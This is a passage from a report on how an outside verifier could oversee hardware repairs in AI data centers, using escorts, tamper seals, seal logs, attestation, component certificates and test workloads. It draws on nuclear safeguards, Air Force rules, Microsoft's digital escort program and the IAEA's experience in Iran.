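| Stage | What the verifier's observer needs to see | What the operator can cover |
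|---|---|---|
| Opening the rack | The seal, the rack number, and every hand and tool that goes in | Nearby screens, cable labels, the network layout |
| Pulling the tray | The number of accelerators and drives, and their serial numbers | Proprietary parts that play no role in the count |
| Fitting the spare | The identity of the new part, and where the old one goes | Prices and supplier paperwork |
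| Testing | Which program runs, and what else is connected | Passwords, model names, customers' data |
| Clearing up | Every object that leaves, checked against the list of what came in | The contents of drives, which the operator can wipe or destroy in view |

A cloth over the neighboring rack protects its cable labels, but someone could also reach behind the cloth to cheat unseen. If that rack has its own seal, the operator can cover everything except the seal, and the observer doesn't need to look inside. Testing is harder to arrange because the screen may show secrets alongside evidence. The two parties could agree on a diagnostic program that displays only serial numbers and a pass or fail for each part, though the verifier would then have to trust the program.

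The verifier also has secrets to keep from the operator, such as which racks it plans to check next, how to recognize a genuine seal by its hidden features, and which kinds of tampering its instruments miss. An escort who spends months beside the same inspector will learn much of this, as well as when the inspector tends to look away. Rotating inspectors would help, as would choosing the racks for extra checks at random and only after work has started.

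The verifier's observer also lacks an ordinary escort's power to stop the work. An operator is unlikely to let a foreign inspector give orders to its technicians. The two sides could instead agree to pause the work whenever the observer objects. The technician would step back and leave the tray where both can see it until they settle the objection. If they cannot, the observer could refuse to reseal the rack, and the verifier would treat everything inside as unverified.

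Even an escort with full authority may hesitate to stop a repair. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates security decisions in AI data centers. An escort who halts the repair of a machine needed for a large training run will face questions from managers, especially if the suspicion proves wrong. The agreement should therefore specify a few events that always trigger a pause, such as finding an unlisted tool or a part with the wrong serial number, so that the escort does not have to defend a personal judgment.

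### Microsoft's digital escorts

Escort rules rely on the escort being able to tell when a technician is doing something wrong. In July 2025, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a program in which many escorts apparently could not tell.

Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the cloud computing services it ran for the US Defense Department. Those engineers were not allowed to work on the systems directly, so for nearly a decade the company used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer would explain a job, such as changing a firewall or fixing a bug, and send the escort the necessary commands. The escort then entered them into the system.

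Many of the escorts knew far less about the systems than the engineers did. Some were former military personnel with little programming experience, and one contractor advertised pay starting at $18 an hour. One escort told ProPublica that the team trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell whether they had. A former Microsoft engineer said an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something else.

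Microsoft replied that it had followed government requirements. It said that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that its escorts had clearances and training in how to protect sensitive data and use the relevant commands. It also said it had an internal process for reviewing requests. The engineers had no direct access, but this gave limited protection if the escort entered whatever they sent. ProPublica described an opening that an attacker could have used, but did not report a known case of sabotage or spying through the program.

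Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud services, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. In August he announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern. He also required an outside audit of the program at the company's expense and opened a separate investigation into whether the engineers had left anything harmful behind. ProPublica reported that month that Microsoft had mentioned escorted access in a security plan it gave the department, but had not disclosed there that the escorted engineers were in China. In September the department barred its cloud vendors from using staff in China and told them to keep detailed records of maintenance by foreign engineers.

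Congress put the exclusion into law in the defense authorization act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The act bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems. This deals with the most alarming problem, the engineers' location, but it does not ensure that an escort can judge a command from an engineer in a permitted country. NIST's catalogue already required technically competent supervisors while the program was running, so the weakness seems to have been more in how people applied the rule than in the rule itself.

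### How far the case applies to hands-on repair

Microsoft's escorts had an easier job in one respect than an escort standing beside an open server. Nothing happened until the escort entered the command, so they could have stopped to ask a colleague first, and the system could keep an exact copy of every instruction. A technician at a rack acts directly and may have finished before the escort understands what has happened.

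On the other hand, many physical acts are easier to judge than computer code. An escort can see without an engineering degree that a technician has removed two accelerators when the work order lists one. The work is also more repetitive than it was for Microsoft's escorts, who dealt with a much wider range of problems. A large data hall may contain thousands of trays of the same design, so an escort who watches the same replacement every day should learn what it normally looks like.

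The Microsoft case therefore has little bearing on whether an escort can follow a part swap, but it is highly relevant to the testing afterwards. Once the technician opens a laptop and runs diagnostics or loads firmware, a nontechnical escort is in almost the same position as Microsoft's escorts. The operator may also be doing part of the work from another building. Guo and Tomlinson describe baseboard management controllers, small processors in each server that let administrators restart it or update its firmware remotely. An escort could watch the technician's hands closely and still miss all of this work.

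Microsoft's escorts also worked for the company or its contractors, and their job was to help its engineers get work done. An escort in that position has a reason to get through the queue quickly, even if the employer is honest.

### Making up for what the escort does not know

Strict scripts like the Air Force's would reduce the knowledge an escort needs. The work order for replacing an accelerator could list each tool, screw and program in sequence, with photographs of the tray before and after. For software, the escort can compare a file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with that of a version experts have approved. If anyone has altered the file, the hashes will not match, even if its name is unchanged.

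This leaves the difficult judgment to reviewers in an office, who have time and can ask for help. It also fits the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which would allow only tested and digitally signed code to run on the systems that handle the most sensitive models. The list is less useful for unexpected faults, because a good technician starts experimenting when the listed steps fail. Work should then stop until somebody approves a new order or an expert arrives.

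Expert escorts are the most direct solution, but they are scarce and expensive. People who can recognize malicious firmware can usually earn more in other work. They would also understand more of the operator's secrets, so an operator might accept an untrained inspector more readily than a skilled one. A verifier could instead look for escorts trained thoroughly on one model of compute tray. They would be much cheaper than general hardware security specialists and could probably handle most physical replacements in a hall that uses that model.

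Recording repairs on video would let a few experts check many more of them. They could slow the footage down, consult each other and compare one repair with hundreds of others. But they would discover any theft or tampering too late to prevent it. The site could partly solve this by keeping every outgoing part in a locked store until someone has reviewed the recording, so that a stolen accelerator could be recovered. This would not help if the technician had already left with copied weights.

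Reviewing only a sample of the recordings would save labor but weaken security. If experts watch a random tenth of the recordings and recognize half of the violations they see, they have a 95% chance of missing a single act of copying. The recordings may also expose secrets, because footage sharp enough to show a serial number may show the layout of the board. The SL5 draft bans all wireless devices from Red Zones, along with cameras and microphones used for collaboration. A verifier that wanted video there would need an explicit exception, perhaps for a wired camera whose recordings stay on site and can be unlocked only by both parties together.

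For an ordinary accelerator replacement, the best arrangement is probably a detailed work order, an escort who knows that model of tray, and a recording that experts check before the old part leaves. Firmware changes and unusual faults need an expert present during the work, because a later review may find the damage only after the machine has returned to service. In both cases, a verifier would also want its own observer present, or at least control over the recording.

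## Removing, replacing and recording seals

Once the technician and the observer have left the rack, the verifier depends on a seal again. How far it can trust that seal depends partly on how all the other seals were handled, because anyone who can take an unused seal from a drawer can open a rack at night, reseal it and write the new number in the log. Most rules on handling seals are meant to prevent such misuse of genuine seals. People with enough skill, time and access can also defeat seals outright, so nuclear custodians do not rely on seals alone.

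### From issue to destruction

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which holds plutonium and other weapons material, has a detailed system. Bonner and Sandoval (2018), in *Tamper Indicating Device*, the laboratory's training manual, follow a seal from purchase to disposal. (The US Energy Department calls seals tamper-indicating devices.)

An administrator buys all the seals and distributes them to custodians, who keep them locked up. When someone needs a seal, the custodian checks that both people on the job are on the authorized list before issuing one. Custodians issue seals in numerical order, so a missing seal leaves a gap in the sequence. The users never have access to the stock. They must keep the seal under their control until they apply it, and return it immediately if they don't use it.

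One person applies the seal and another checks its number and fit, since nobody may perform and check the same action. Both must know the amount, form and type of material in the container, so neither can rely only on what the other says. In a data hall, both people would need to know which trays are in the rack before they close it.

Before cutting off a seal, the pair inspect it for damage and compare its number with the laboratory's material accounts. They must then destroy it so that nobody can use it again, for example by crushing a metal seal and punching holes in it. Staff who need only half of an adhesive seal for a small vial must also destroy the other half and record that they did so.

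The paperwork must include the seal number, the location, the date, the signatures of everyone involved and a reference to the matching transaction in the material accounts. It does not have to include the time of day. That may be enough for a can of plutonium that stays shut for months, but it would not distinguish two openings of the same rack in one shift. Trainees learn that "if an action is not documented, it did not happen." Custodians count their stock of seals at least once a year, and the administrator audits them annually. When a custodian leaves, the old and new custodians count every seal together and change the lock.

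Los Alamos formerly used colored borders on its adhesive seals to show whether anyone had measured the contents. Green meant a full verification, yellow meant a simpler confirmation, and red meant no measurement or one the laboratory could not defend. A data center could use similar colors, since an intact seal doesn't otherwise show whether anyone has checked the rack. The laboratory still has a blue quarantine seal, which only its material control team applies and ordinary users may not remove.

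The U.S. Department of Energy now leaves more of these details to each site. In August 2026 it replaced its order on nuclear material control with a broader one, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026). Contractors must still have access controls, surveillance and containment, but they set out the specifics in a plan that a federal official approves. Requirements in existing contracts remain in force until somebody formally changes them. Site-specific plans may suit a department that supervises its own laboratories, but a verifier monitoring many data centers would probably prefer one set of seal rules for all of them.

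### The Air Force's rules

The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), which contains the current two-person rule, allows only two-person teams to install seals or verify that they are intact. The people who store and account for seals must not be responsible for installing them. The same separation applies to the dies that stamp a distinctive mark into soft metal seals, because anyone with a die could make a convincing copy.

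The Air Force rule is slightly stricter than the one at Los Alamos, where custodians may not apply or remove seals that come from the stock they manage, but may act as the second person who checks the work. Two people at Los Alamos could therefore control a seal from the cabinet to the container. In the Air Force it would take at least three, because neither installer may manage the stock.

Teams must check a seal immediately after installing it. On aircraft, they also check it before and after any nearby work, though crews responding to an alert check only afterwards. Checking before and after nearby work is also sensible in a data hall, where a technician repairing one rack works within reach of the seals on neighboring racks. The two checks let the verifier tell whether any damage happened during the repair. The Air Force also requires training seals to look different from real ones, so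 that a practice seal cannot end up on a weapon.

The most useful precedent for server repair is the split-combination arrangement at missile launch control centers, where one qualified person watches a door while a maintenance team works. If the watcher knows one of the combinations, the team must also seal the door. The U.S. Air Force issues numbered seals to the team each day and does not let it keep unused ones on site. The team must confirm the seal's number with someone elsewhere when it seals the door and again when it deliberately breaks the seal. A dishonest technician would then have no spare seal, and the person elsewhere would know which number should be on the door. A verifier could do the same for a data hall by issuing each morning only as many seals as the day's work orders require, plus a few for mistakes, and collecting the unused ones in the evening.

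The Air Force lets approved tamper indicators, such as seals, replace a two-person team around some stored components, but not around a component that carries an operational code nobody can overwrite. This is probably because a seal reveals access only afterwards, when a thief may already have copied the code. Model weights raise the same problem. If the verifier finds a broken seal on a drive that holds them, replacing the drive will not undo any copying.

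### Planned removal, accidents and unexplained breakage

A planned removal has a work order, a named team and an agreed time, all recorded before anyone cuts the wire. Accidental breakage happens during authorized work, for example when a technician's cart catches the seal on the next rack. Breakage is unexplained when someone finds a seal broken or altered and nobody can account for it.

The U.S. Air Force sets a minimum response to a broken seal. The unit has its weapons safety manager investigate and report the event, and keeps control of the system until the matter is resolved. It then checks the integrity of the weapon system and reseals it only if that integrity is assured. Resealing before this check would protect any tampering that had already occurred. In a data hall, the verifier could put something like Los Alamos's quarantine seal on the rack in the meantime, to stop further changes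 without implying that anyone had approved the contents.

The rules are more lenient about accidental breaks. In 2013 the U.S. Air Force told its commands to set their own procedures for seals broken accidentally during authorized work. As written, the current instruction waives only the mishap report for such accidents, so the unit should still check the equipment before resealing it.

The exemption makes sense within a military unit, where formally investigating every snagged wire would waste time and discourage people from reporting accidents. A verifier should be more careful, because a technician who opened the wrong rack on purpose would also claim to have caught the seal with a cart. The verifier could accept a break as accidental if the observer saw it happen or a camera recorded it, and otherwise treat it as unexplained. Counting accidents by team and by rack would also help, because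 four broken seals on the same rack would be suspicious, even though one in 500 repairs is unremarkable.

The IAEA's rule on fast reporting covers accidents and emergencies, but its glossary also counts a seal as compromised when the state removes it under an agreement to notify the agency in advance. Even an expected removal therefore interrupts the agency's knowledge of what is inside, and the agency needs to know when the interruption began.

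### Who may touch the verifier's seal

By default, only the verifier's inspectors should apply, check or remove its seals. The operator may break a seal in an emergency, such as a rack fire, but must then report it. Any other handling by the operator needs prior agreement. This arrangement costs little when seals are rarely opened but becomes expensive when the work is frequent, as nuclear planners have found with spent fuel.

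Sweden plans to pack its spent nuclear fuel at an encapsulation plant and send it in sealed transport casks to a deep repository for burial. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes shipments on most days for several decades. Someone must seal each cask at the plant, then check and remove the seal at the repository. With invented but plausible figures of 200 shipments a year for 40 years, there would be 8,000 sealings and 8,000 removals. According to the paper's abstract, performing all of these steps would be an onerous burden for IAEA inspectors.

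According to the same abstract, in 2017 the agency let operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both, so it would still need an inspector permanently at one of the two Swedish sites. It is unclear whether this limit still applies. The 2022 IAEA glossary allows for agreed removals with advance notice, but does not establish that one operator may both apply and remove a seal.

The limit is there for a good reason. When operators both apply and remove a seal, no inspector ever sees it on the cask, and all of the evidence has to come from instruments. Having an inspector apply the seal tells the agency what was in the cask when it closed, while having one remove it lets the agency examine both the seal and the cask before anyone unloads the fuel. The Sandia researchers proposed to develop seals good enough for operators to apply, verify and remove with the agency's approval.

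A server repair without an inspector is the case the agency did not allow. The operator's technician takes one seal off the rack and puts another on an hour later. The repair also changes the rack's contents, whereas a fuel cask should arrive with the same fuel it left with. However, a verifier can reopen a suspicious rack the following week, which isn't possible with a buried canister. A data center could therefore tolerate somewhat weaker sealing than a repository, provided the verifier actually reopens racks from time to time.

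### What the verifier must know at each step

Researchers at Sandia and the UK Atomic Energy Authority had studied this kind of delegation well before the Swedish proposal. *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators* (Mangan, Drayer and colleagues, 1990) sets out the conditions under which operators could take over some of the inspectors' tasks when nuclear material is shipped.

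In the main case, an inspector verifies the material, seals the cask and leaves. If the cask then stays with the shipper for long, an inspector has to check the seal again before departure. The receiving operator confirms that the seal arrived intact and removes it to unload the cask. An inspector comes later to examine the seal and its data. Until that visit, the agency does not know whether continuity of knowledge was maintained during the journey.

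A simple wire seal is inadequate here because the seal is off and the cask is open by the time the inspector arrives, and the inspector cannot tell from a cut wire when it was cut. The operator could have cut it on Monday, spent two days with the contents and reported removing it on Wednesday. Mangan and colleagues therefore required an electronic seal that stores the date and time of every closing and opening. The record must match the inspector's time of sealing and the operator's stated time of removal, with no other events in between. The inspector must also be able to examine the cask itself, since someone might have entered it without touching the seal.

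Even a perfect seal record doesn't show what happened to the cask between the seal's removal and the inspection. A camera in the receiving area can cover that period, but it might be filming the wrong cask. The researchers considered a scenario in which the operator shows the camera an identical-looking cask and opens the real one out of view. The verifier would then have the correct opening time from a genuine seal, but its continuous video would show a cask it had never sealed.

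They proposed two ways to prevent this. One is to connect the seal electronically to the camera system before removal and keep it connected until the seal is off, so that the recording shows the seal's number and its change of status. This works only if a seal outside the camera's view cannot be connected. The other is to give the cask its own identity, for instance with a second seal that serves only as a label and is hard to copy or transfer. The operator would have no reason to touch this second seal.

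Honest operators also need protection, because they will be blamed if the equipment fails. Mangan and colleagues wanted a simple connection that required little skill and clearly confirmed that the data had gone through. The operator should be able to read the seal's status but not change it. They also warned that inspectors can make mistakes, although they expected this to be rare. If something does go wrong, accurate times let investigators concentrate on what was in reach at that moment instead of checking the whole site.

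The study also covered operators who apply seals. If a cask must stay open for a while after an inspector has verified its contents, it has to remain under surveillance until the operator closes it. An inspector must then confirm that the operator applied the seal correctly before anyone removes the seal. A repaired rack is similarly vulnerable between the final check of its equipment and the new seal, when ten unobserved minutes could invalidate the check.

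The problem of lookalikes is, if anything, worse in a data hall. Racks stay in place, and a large number painted on the frame would identify each one on camera. But compute trays come in thousands of identical copies, and technicians carry them to benches and storerooms. If a tray leaves the camera's view for repair, the verifier needs a way to confirm that the same tray came back. A fairly cheap solution would be to fix a hard-to-transfer label to each tray when the verifier records the baseline.

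These requirements come from an analysis on paper, not a trial, and the researchers did not calculate how much inspection time their approach would save. They expected that anyone considering such an arrangement would need to think seriously about the implications of accidental equipment failures before agreeing to it.

### Licensed workshops for truck tachographs

Outside the nuclear industry, regulators have delegated resealing on a much larger scale. Trucks and buses in the European Union carry tachographs, devices that record speed and driving time so that authorities can enforce rest breaks. Drivers and their employers have an incentive to falsify the record. Under the EU's 2014 tachograph regulation, only workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers approved by national authorities may install or repair the devices. They confirm that a tachograph works properly, then seal it with their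 own registered mark.

Approved workshops can break the seals for repair or recalibration, and trained control officers can break them for an inspection. Other mechanics may break a seal only when a repair or modification to the vehicle requires it. In that case, a written statement of the date, time and reason must stay on board, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days. Workshops must also inspect every tachograph at least once every two years. Technicians identify themselves to a digital tachograph with a workshop card, which is valid for at most a year, and the device stores a record of each calibration.

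The authorities review each workshop's procedures at least every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. Member states must also guard against conflicts of interest between workshops and trucking companies, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect every workshop to be honest. If the 10% are drawn at random each year, a corrupt workshop has a 59% chance of avoiding an unannounced audit for five years (0.9^5). Roadside inspectors still find manipulated tachographs, so the system has not eliminated fraud.

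A workshop that loses its license can no longer serve its many customers, whereas an operator's in-house technicians work only for the operator, which is the party under suspicion. A verifier that wanted to delegate could therefore license an independent company to reseal racks at several data centers, and pay it from a fund that both sides contribute to. If the operator chose and paid the company directly, the company might worry more about losing the contract than about missing a violation.

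The seven-day limit would not transfer well to servers. A truck with a broken seal is still a single truck, and its tachograph keeps recording, but an operator could replace every accelerator in an unsealed rack within a week. The same team should therefore fit the new seal before leaving the rack.

### A log entry for the compute-tray repair

This invented example shows how a seal log might record the replacement of a failed accelerator. The rack door has a numbered single-use seal and a reusable electronic seal that records the time of each opening.

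| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opening | No. 212, 14 March, rack B07, front door |
| Reason | Planned: work order 5531, failed accelerator in tray 11 |
| People | Operator's technician K.L.; verifier's observer M.S. |
| Old seal | No. 004817, applied 2 March; intact at 10:02, removed at 10:04 |
| Electronic seal | Opened 10:04, closed 11:26; no other events since 2 March |
| Camera | Rack number, seal and both people in view from 10:01 to 11:28 |
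| Part in | Accelerator A-7745, left the spares store at 09:51 |
| Part out | Accelerator A-3391, reached the failed-parts store at 11:35 |
| Re-verification | Passed at 11:20; the only change from the baseline is the declared one |
| New seal | No. 004902, issued 09:45, applied 11:26; number confirmed off site at 11:28 |
| Old seal destroyed | 11:40, both people present |

The entry is useful because it can be checked against other people's records of the same events. The operator has the work order, the verifier has the camera footage and the list of seal numbers, and the two stores have their own counts. The example still has a gap, because the failed accelerator leaves the camera's view by 11:28 and doesn't reach the store until 11:35. The observer should walk there with it, or a corridor camera should cover the route.

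Suppose that someone returns to rack B07 at 02:10 on 20 March without a work order, replaces a working accelerator with a dead one from the failed-parts store, and fits a new seal, all in 15 minutes. When the verifier compares the records, the electronic seal has recorded an opening that does not appear in the log, and the camera has recorded a person at the rack when no work was scheduled. The seal on the door is no longer number 004902, a seal is missing from the stock, and the failed-parts store is one accelerator short. The intruder might explain away one of these discrepancies but would have trouble explaining all of them.

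The verifier has to compare individual entries, not just monthly totals, because the total will still be correct if one failed accelerator disappears and a clerk counts another one twice. The clocks must also agree. If the camera runs 20 minutes slow, a 15-minute intrusion just after an authorized repair could look like part of the repair.

Honest mistakes will also cause mismatches. With 40 openings a month, 20 handwritten items in each entry and one error in every 200 items, the log would contain four errors a month. Staff who investigate four false alarms every month may stop taking them seriously. Automatic recording would help reduce these errors. The IAEA has introduced a passive seal with a handheld reader that records where, when and by whom the seal was attached and checked. The agency previously managed this information by hand. According to the IAEA, inspectors can also check the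 seal on site instead of taking it back to Vienna. On-site checking is close to essential for server repairs, because the verifier needs to know whether the old seal was genuine before the technician starts work.

A careful operator would write a false work order instead of attempting the night-time intrusion. The technician would then open the rack during the day, remove a working accelerator as "failed" and install a spare. The seal numbers, camera times and stock counts would all agree, because the opening was declared and only the reason for it was false. Someone would have to test the removed part to detect this.

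## Checking equipment again after a part is swapped

Testing the removed accelerator would show whether a "failed" part still works, but the verifier also has to find out what the technician left in the rack. Re-verification is the set of checks that establish, after an opening, that the equipment matches the baseline apart from the declared change. For a repaired compute tray, it has to answer four questions:

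- Is the new part the one the operator declared?
- Has the verifier approved its firmware and configuration?
- Has anyone added or altered anything physical?
- Does the tray behave as it did before the repair?

After a part is swapped, the verifier needs to check the hardware, firmware and performance separately. A genuine accelerator with the right serial number may run altered firmware, and approved firmware will also run on a board with an extra chip soldered to it. A tray with the right parts and firmware might still run slowly, and the verifier would then have to find out whether the cause is a loose connector or something more serious, such as tampering.

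### Recertification and remeasurement

The U.S. Air Force certifies a critical nuclear weapon component only after an approved technical procedure, and staff must cover the component's label whenever it is not certified for use. Even an undamaged component loses its certification if it was stored improperly and investigators cannot rule out tampering, or if someone connects it to an interface that the Air Force has not certified. The interface rule would transfer well to a data hall because it does not depend on suspicion or evidence of harm. If a technician plugged an unapproved laptop into a tray, the tray would go back for re-verification, even if the technician only wanted to read an error log.

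Nuclear material is easier to check again than electronic equipment in one respect, because it has no firmware. When a seal or camera leaves IAEA inspectors in doubt, they can measure the material again. They can use instruments that detect radiation without damaging the item, or send a small sample to a laboratory for a more exact result. The agency distinguishes three sizes of discrepancy. A gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect means that some of it is still there, and a bias defect means that only a small fraction is missing. A quick measurement can reveal an empty container, but detecting the removal of a small amount requires precise analysis. The agency therefore divides the items it checks among several methods.

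A compute tray could have similar defects. Switching on the tray would reveal an empty dummy, and counting the accelerators would reveal a missing one, but finding one small altered chip might require a laboratory.

Nuclear operators also have to report the basis for each figure. They use different codes for a batch they have just measured, one measured at another site, and one measured earlier but not remeasured. A data center could make the same distinction in its list of spare parts, so that nobody mistakes a supplier's claim for an inspection result.

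### A record that nobody can rebuild

Measuring again restores confidence only if inspectors know what total to expect. The IAEA no longer knows that total for Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) continuously monitor its production of rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge components. Iran stopped implementing the agreement in February 2021, and although the IAEA's cameras kept recording, inspectors could not see the footage. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all the equipment it had installed under the agreement, including 27 cameras, and inspectors stored it in Iran under seal. The IAEA had also lost some of the data from before the removal, so it could not fully establish how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran had made since February 2021.

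According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), cameras at the Natanz enrichment plant had monitored withdrawals of stored centrifuges to replace damaged or failed ones. Inspectors still visited regularly and could see which groups of centrifuges were installed, but without the footage they could not tell how many spares had left storage or whether each had replaced a broken machine.

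According to the same report, re-establishing the agency's knowledge if Iran returned to the agreement would require Iran to hand over all its records. The agency would have to check that the records were consistent, apply additional safeguards measures and establish that the stored camera data were complete and accurate. Even if this went well, the agency expected considerable difficulty in reconciling Iran's declared inventory with the situation before February 2021. By November 2022 the agency had gone almost two years without verifying centrifuge production, including about five months with no equipment installed (IAEA, 2022). In September 2025 it concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) that it would not be able to restore this knowledge.

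By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the attacks had destroyed two buildings at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges. In November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026), inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and Iran said talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of further attacks. One enrichment plant never had a baseline. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes this plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began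 that morning, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but it estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors who regained access could compare their measurements with that estimate. They have no such figure for centrifuges, because nobody outside Iran knows how many its workshops made after February 2021.

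A verifier of AI chips would be somewhat better placed than inspectors counting centrifuges in Iran, which builds its own. Most data center operators buy accelerators from a few manufacturers, whose sales records could supply an independent total. After a year without monitoring, the verifier could recount the accelerators in the halls and compare the result with the number the operator had bought. The recount would show how many were missing, but it could not show where they had gone or whether someone had copied model weights during that year.

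### Attestation

The quickest way to check a new accelerator's firmware is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it has started. Designs vary, but the process generally works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of firmware before running it and adds the hash to a running record.
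3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the record.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the record with the values it has approved.

In a common design, the chip updates its record as follows:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece of firmware)

Each value depends on everything before it, so malicious firmware can't erase the evidence that it was loaded. Changing the order of the pieces also changes the result. The random number prevents the operator from replaying a previous week's good report. The exchange usually takes seconds once the tray has restarted.

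Aarne (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that existing attestation can show, for example, that a chip is a real Nvidia product with the latest security updates. This covers much of the firmware check and part of the identity check, but it does not show where the chip is. A genuine accelerator in another room could produce an equally genuine report, so an observer still has to match the report to the part in the tray, for instance by reading the serial number on the module.

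The comparison is also only as reliable as the list of approved values. A verifier that accepts the manufacturer's list also accepts any flaw or hidden function in the manufacturer's firmware. The Air Force has an organization independent of the developers check critical weapons software for unintended functions, particularly malicious ones. Reviewing AI server firmware in a similar way would be a substantial job because the firmware changes often, but the verifier would need to review each version only once, not once per tray.

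Checking only the new part can be a mistake. A tray contains many small processors besides the accelerators, including those that control its network cards and remote management, and attestation may not cover all of them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. After one of these accelerators is replaced, the verifier should have the main processor attest as well.

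Since 2025, researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat the protections that make attestation trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers never promised that their products would withstand them. This exclusion is a serious limitation for a verifier when the suspected party owns the building, though it may be reasonable for a cloud customer who worries mainly about hackers.

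Attestation is still useful because attacking the hardware of hundreds of trays would be riskier for an operator than editing a spreadsheet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA does, rather than impossible. Aarne similarly proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so that an attacker would have to defeat the chip's protections and also account for the time spent with the tray. Aarne adds that much of the technology exists only in scattered pieces, and that nobody can write it into an agreement until there are precise standards.

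### Signed lists of components

An accelerator's attestation gives little information about the rest of the tray. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has defined platform certificates to cover the other components. A platform certificate is a signed list of a computer's components, with details such as each one's manufacturer, model and serial number. It is tied to a security chip on the computer's main board, so nobody can simply attach it to another machine.

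When someone changes a component, a delta certificate records what they added, removed or modified. In the example of rack B07, the original certificate for tray 11 would list accelerator A-3391, and the delta certificate would list A-3391 as removed and A-7745 as added. To check the tray, the verifier starts with the original list, applies every delta in order and compares the result with the components that the tray now reports. Any remaining difference is an undeclared change. Software can do this in minutes. The certificates also form a repair history, which the verifier can compare with the seal log.

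NIST demonstrated the approach in a 2022 practice guide, SP 1800-34, using laptops and servers from several manufacturers. The guide covers checking machines on delivery and again during use, so an organization can notice a swapped component months after purchase. It deals with ordinary business computers, but a rack of AI accelerators would need certificates for more kinds of parts.

The signature on a delta certificate proves only who vouched for the change. If the operator's technician signs it, the verifier has the operator's word in a form that is hard to alter later. In a monitored facility, the verifier's observer should also sign, after reading the serial number on the part. The check also relies on components to report their own identities, but cables, connectors and heat sinks usually have no electronic identity, and someone who adds a hidden device can design it to report nothing.

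### Looking for physical changes

Photographs are the simplest way to check for added parts. The verifier photographs the tray when recording the baseline and again after the repair, and software highlights the differences. This takes minutes if the camera and tray are always in the same position. The comparison should reveal an extra module, a missing component or a rerouted cable, but only where the camera can see. Much of the board in an AI server lies under heat sinks and cooling plates, and removing them for a photograph would create another opportunity for tampering or damage.

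X-ray images show some of what is beneath a part's surface, including hidden chips and internal wiring. However, they take longer than photographs, and few data halls are likely to have the equipment. An operator may also object that X-rays of its boards reveal trade secrets. X-rays are probably most practical at the spares store, where the verifier can image parts in batches before anyone needs them and then seal them. The verifier would then only need to take photographs on the day of the repair.

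Boards can also be compared electrically, by sending a weak signal into the power lines or other circuits and recording how they respond at different frequencies. An added component usually changes the response slightly, even if it is hidden from view. Unaltered boards also differ slightly from one another because no two components are identical, and temperature and the fit of a connector affect the result. The verifier therefore has to measure many good boards to learn the normal range, and will miss any alteration whose effect falls within it.

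None of these methods will reliably find a change inside a chip. If someone has altered the circuit during manufacture, the package and its markings may look the same as any other. Detecting the change can require specialists to take the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it. A verifier could do this for a few randomly chosen spares, much as nuclear inspectors send a few samples to a laboratory. That would give some assurance about the batch, but it could not clear any particular accelerator still in use.

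### Test workloads

A test workload is a calculation that the tray runs so that the verifier can compare the answers and speed with expected values. The verifier supplies fresh random inputs so that the operator cannot prepare the answers in advance, and either knows the correct results or can check them with little computation. The verifier can also fill each accelerator's memory with random data and request parts of it back, which would expose a module with less memory than declared. Nvidia's diagnostic tests for data center GPUs take from a few seconds to more than an hour, depending on how thorough they are.

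Such tests can expose a missing accelerator, a slower model with a false label or a badly fitted cooling plate. They cannot easily show that a part is no better than declared, because an operator could install a more powerful accelerator and limit its speed until the inspectors leave. They also would not normally reveal malicious firmware that waits for a particular signal, or a listening device that is not involved in the calculation.

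The verifier should time the calculation with its own clock and, if possible, measure the tray's power at the supply cable with its own meter. Nvidia's H100 accelerators have built-in counters for operations, memory use and power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that firmware can access such counters, and that their designers intended them for debugging, not for resisting tampering.

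A check that equipment performs "as before" also needs a tolerance, because a new accelerator may run a little faster or slower than the one it replaced, and a warm room can slow both. The verifier should compare the new accelerator's results with the range for healthy accelerators of the same model, then record them as that accelerator's baseline.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

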